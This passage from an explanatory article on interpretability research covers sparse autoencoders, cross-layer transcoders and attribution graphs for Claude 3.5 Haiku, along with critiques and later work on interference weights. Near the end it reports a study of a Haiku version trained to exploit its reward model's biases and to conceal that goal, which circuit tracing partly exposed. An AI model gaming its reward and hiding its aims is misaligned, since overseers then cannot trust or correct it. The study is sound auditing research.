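Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders beat standard methods on some individual datasets, but adding them to those methods didn't consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They don't rule out other uses, and they cite earlier successes, such as removing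 bias from classifiers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored both negative studies, so the results aren't fully independent.

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is probably that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs examples of a concept chosen in advance. When Claude 3 Sonnet falsely answered that it had forgotten a word on request, Templeton and colleagues noticed an active feature for internal conflict. When they strengthened that feature, the model correctly answered that it couldn't forget the word. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods did about as well on the discovery tasks they tried, including spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

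In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find real features. They built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. How much this matters for language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble a model's activity, and on whether models have a definite set of true features. Anthropic's researchers had left the second question open in January 2024, when they wrote that features might be "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". If so, the low recovery rate is less damaging, but the case for sparse autoencoders then depends on their usefulness, which the 2025 results call into question.

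## What did he help build for tracing circuits in language models?

To explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers need to know what features it has and which ones activate which others. Turner worked on this problem in two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

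Each paper has 27 authors and lists Turner as a core contributor, a label the methods paper gives to eight people. He therefore had a more central role in this project than in the 2023 paper on features, but the label doesn't show which parts of the work he did.

### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity at one point into features, but it doesn't break down the computation that leads to the next point. The MLP layers in between are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on whatever else is active. A transcoder gets around this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

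The numbers that each token carries through the model are called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output. Let *x*ₘ be the residual stream at layer *m* and *y*ₘ the output of the MLP there. The transcoder computes

*a*ₘ = JumpReLU(*E*ₘ*x*ₘ)

*ŷ*ₘ = *D*₁ₘ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₘ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₘₘ*a*ₘ

where *a*ₘ lists the activations of the features that read from layer *m*, and *ŷ*ₘ is the imitation of *y*ₘ. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training chooses the weights *E* and *D* to minimise

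Σₘ ‖*ŷ*ₘ − *y*ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c*‖*d*ᵢ‖*a*ᵢ)

As with the sparse autoencoder, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on active features. Here *d*ᵢ is all of feature *i*'s output weights joined into one vector, and *c* is a setting the researchers choose. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty barely grows when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

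Ameisen and colleagues then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. The modified model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The modified model is still a rough substitute, because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

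### Drawing the graph for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the team corrects the substitute by adding back the difference between each imitated MLP output and the real one. It also freezes the attention patterns, which set how much each position in the text draws on the others, and the denominators that the model uses to normalise its activity. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but it is built to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the method works. Freezing these values simplifies the interactions between features, so that the direct effect of one active feature on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

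Suppose a "Texas" feature reads from layer 3 and a "say Austin" feature reads from layer 6, both on the same token. To keep the (invented) numbers small, let the residual stream have two dimensions and ignore normalisation. The Texas feature adds to the outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 before the Austin feature reads the result. If its output weights for those layers are (0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), they add up to (0.8, 0.4). If the Austin feature's input weights are (1, −0.5), the weight between the two features is

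0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.6

If the Texas feature is active at strength 2, the edge from Texas to Austin is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the other edges into the Austin feature add up to 0.5, its total input is 1.7, and it activates when its threshold is below 1.7. For features on different tokens, the calculation also includes the frozen attention that carries information from one token to the other.

Edges like this one make up the attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors that the team added back. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. For each node, the program converts the incoming edges to positive shares that add up to 1, then it multiplies the shares along every route to the output. If feature A supplies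 half the input to feature B, and B supplies 40% of the input to the output, that route gives A an influence of 0.2. By default the program keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the total influence, typically a tenth of all nodes. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Cross-layer features also shorten the paths through the graph. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when the team used a separate transcoder for each layer. Models often amplify the same feature over several layers. With per-layer transcoders, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer.

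### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because the team could record what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows one route for the answer's last digit and another for its rough size.

On the first route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. On the second, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums around 92. The two sum features together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

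The combination features work like entries in a lookup table. The model needs this intermediate step because a single feature can't detect every pair that adds up to 5 directly from the two numbers without also activating for wrong pairs. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, since the same four contributions appear in both. If the inputs for the first two pairs both exceed the feature's threshold, the input for at least one of the other two must exceed it as well.

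The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 shut down the whole last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model then output 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size route but left the last digit unchanged. This is good evidence that the original model uses two fairly separate routes.

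The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret. An answer of 98 looks as though the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have produced 92 (from 6 + 6), but it produced 91. The authors warn readers not to read much into such patterns. They also admit that they mislabelled features when they looked only at ordinary text, for instance taking the feature for 6 plus 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. Arithmetic is easier to check than most topics, so labels for features about refusal or deception are probably less reliable.

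### Dallas, and a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to check whether Haiku reasons in steps or recalls a memorised association when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the shortcut and the two-step route operate together.

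When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it identifies the state before naming the capital.

In a second case, Haiku rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Changing the same features at other positions had no effect. The team had expected the model to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they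 examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

### What the graphs leave out

These are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. It freezes the attention patterns, so it can show what information moved between positions but not why. In one example, the model correctly chooses option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but only through separate manual work.

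The transcoder's errors can also hide the important step. When the team tried a garbled request for malware, which the model refused, nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Larger transcoders reduce the errors but can split a concept into too many features. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Researchers can group related features by hand, but the simplified diagram then depends partly on their judgement.

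### Does the substitute work the same way as the model?

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output and still compute it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues want the transcoder to compute outputs the way the model does, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, but their evidence that it does is mixed. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated well with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model (rank correlation 0.72). Changes made to both the real model and the transcoder version had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

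The tests on individual circuits are also less strict than they may seem. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their technique holds activity fixed within that range, so some effects on other features match the graph automatically. Effects on the model's answer, such as "Sacramento", don't have this problem, so they are more informative.

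Later criticism focused on the cross-layer design. An early feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller training penalty than separate features at each layer would. For example, if *c* is 1, a feature with activation 1 whose output weights for one layer have length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. If it writes equally strongly to a second layer, the combined length becomes √2 and the penalty rises to only 0.89. Adding a separate feature at the second layer instead would bring the total to 1.52. The penalty therefore pushes training toward features that skip the intermediate step and go straight from input to answer.

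Researchers demonstrated this with a small hand-built network that checked whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. One layer made the comparisons and a second combined them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, replacing the two-step calculation with a lookup table. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder also attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from per-layer transcoders spread it across the model.

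One reply is that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which the 16-input test couldn't show. The Gemma result is also indirect, since nobody knows Gemma's true circuits. But the training penalty encourages skipping steps, and Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a related problem. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. It seems reasonable to trust a graph more when it shows an intermediate step, as with Dallas, than when it shows none.

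Researchers can also trace circuits without a trained replacement, which avoids the question of whether the replacement is faithful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly through MLP neurons, which they report are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found neurons substantially worse than transcoder features on their measures, which included how easily people or models could interpret them. The two results may be compatible, because a small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret.

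Other groups can now test the method. Anthropic announced a public version in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* on 29 May 2025, which participants in its fellowship programme built with Decode Research. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe the software library in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* largely follows the original procedure but uses plain ReLU instead of JumpReLU. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, lists open cross-layer transcoders for small Llama and Gemma models.

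### The authors' view on safety audits

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a study of a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this goal. The graphs linked features for these biases to some of the model's answers. The team was surprised that the features were active throughout conversations with users, even when the biases weren't relevant.

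This suggests that circuit tracing could help auditors find hidden goals. But the team already knew the goal, which an auditor usually wouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about the approach but warn against exaggerating how ready it is. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters for safety. They write that an audit that found nothing wrong should only slightly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

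They also call the method a "stepping stone" and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to understand models.

### Towards a "connectome"

An attribution graph covers one prompt. A more ambitious aim is to read the weights between features directly, which would describe the model's behaviour on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say this would let them estimate a "connectome" of the replacement model, but they caution that the original model may not use the same algorithms. Turner may have chosen the word "connectome", given his background in mapping brain tissue, but the paper has no record of who did.

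The main obstacle is interference. In the earlier example of superposition, three features shared two neurons. If a model passes these features through the two neurons and reads them out again, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. The −0.5 weights serve no purpose in the model and exist only because the features share neurons. With millions of features, such weights can make unrelated concepts look connected.

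Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from July, that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. The note is unusually clear about Turner's contribution. Chris Olah did most of the experiments and writing, while Turner explored ways to detect interference weights in other settings, which motivated the use of those methods in the note. One method ranks weights by their average effect when their features are active, because a large weight between features that are never active together does nothing.

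Turner is first author of a 2026 follow-up with Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out the weights between all its tokens, text positions, features and outputs, which gave them about 331 million weights to examine.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

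The paper measures two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when the researchers remove the weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight that adds 1 to a single token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, effectiveness on one prediction is roughly ½*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. That gives 0.125 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.0005 when *p* is 0.001. The weight to "utions" can therefore be large but have almost no effect, because other parts of the model make that token so unlikely.

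Effectiveness was a good measure for finding weights that could be removed with little effect on the model. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the middle of the range included both helpful and harmful ones.

The remaining circuit was far too large to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, which implies tens of millions of useful weights even after allowing for measurement error. About 2.4% of the weights might account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that no other way of ranking weights would do much better with these features. They think the next step is to find better units for describing the model, so that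 far fewer connections matter.
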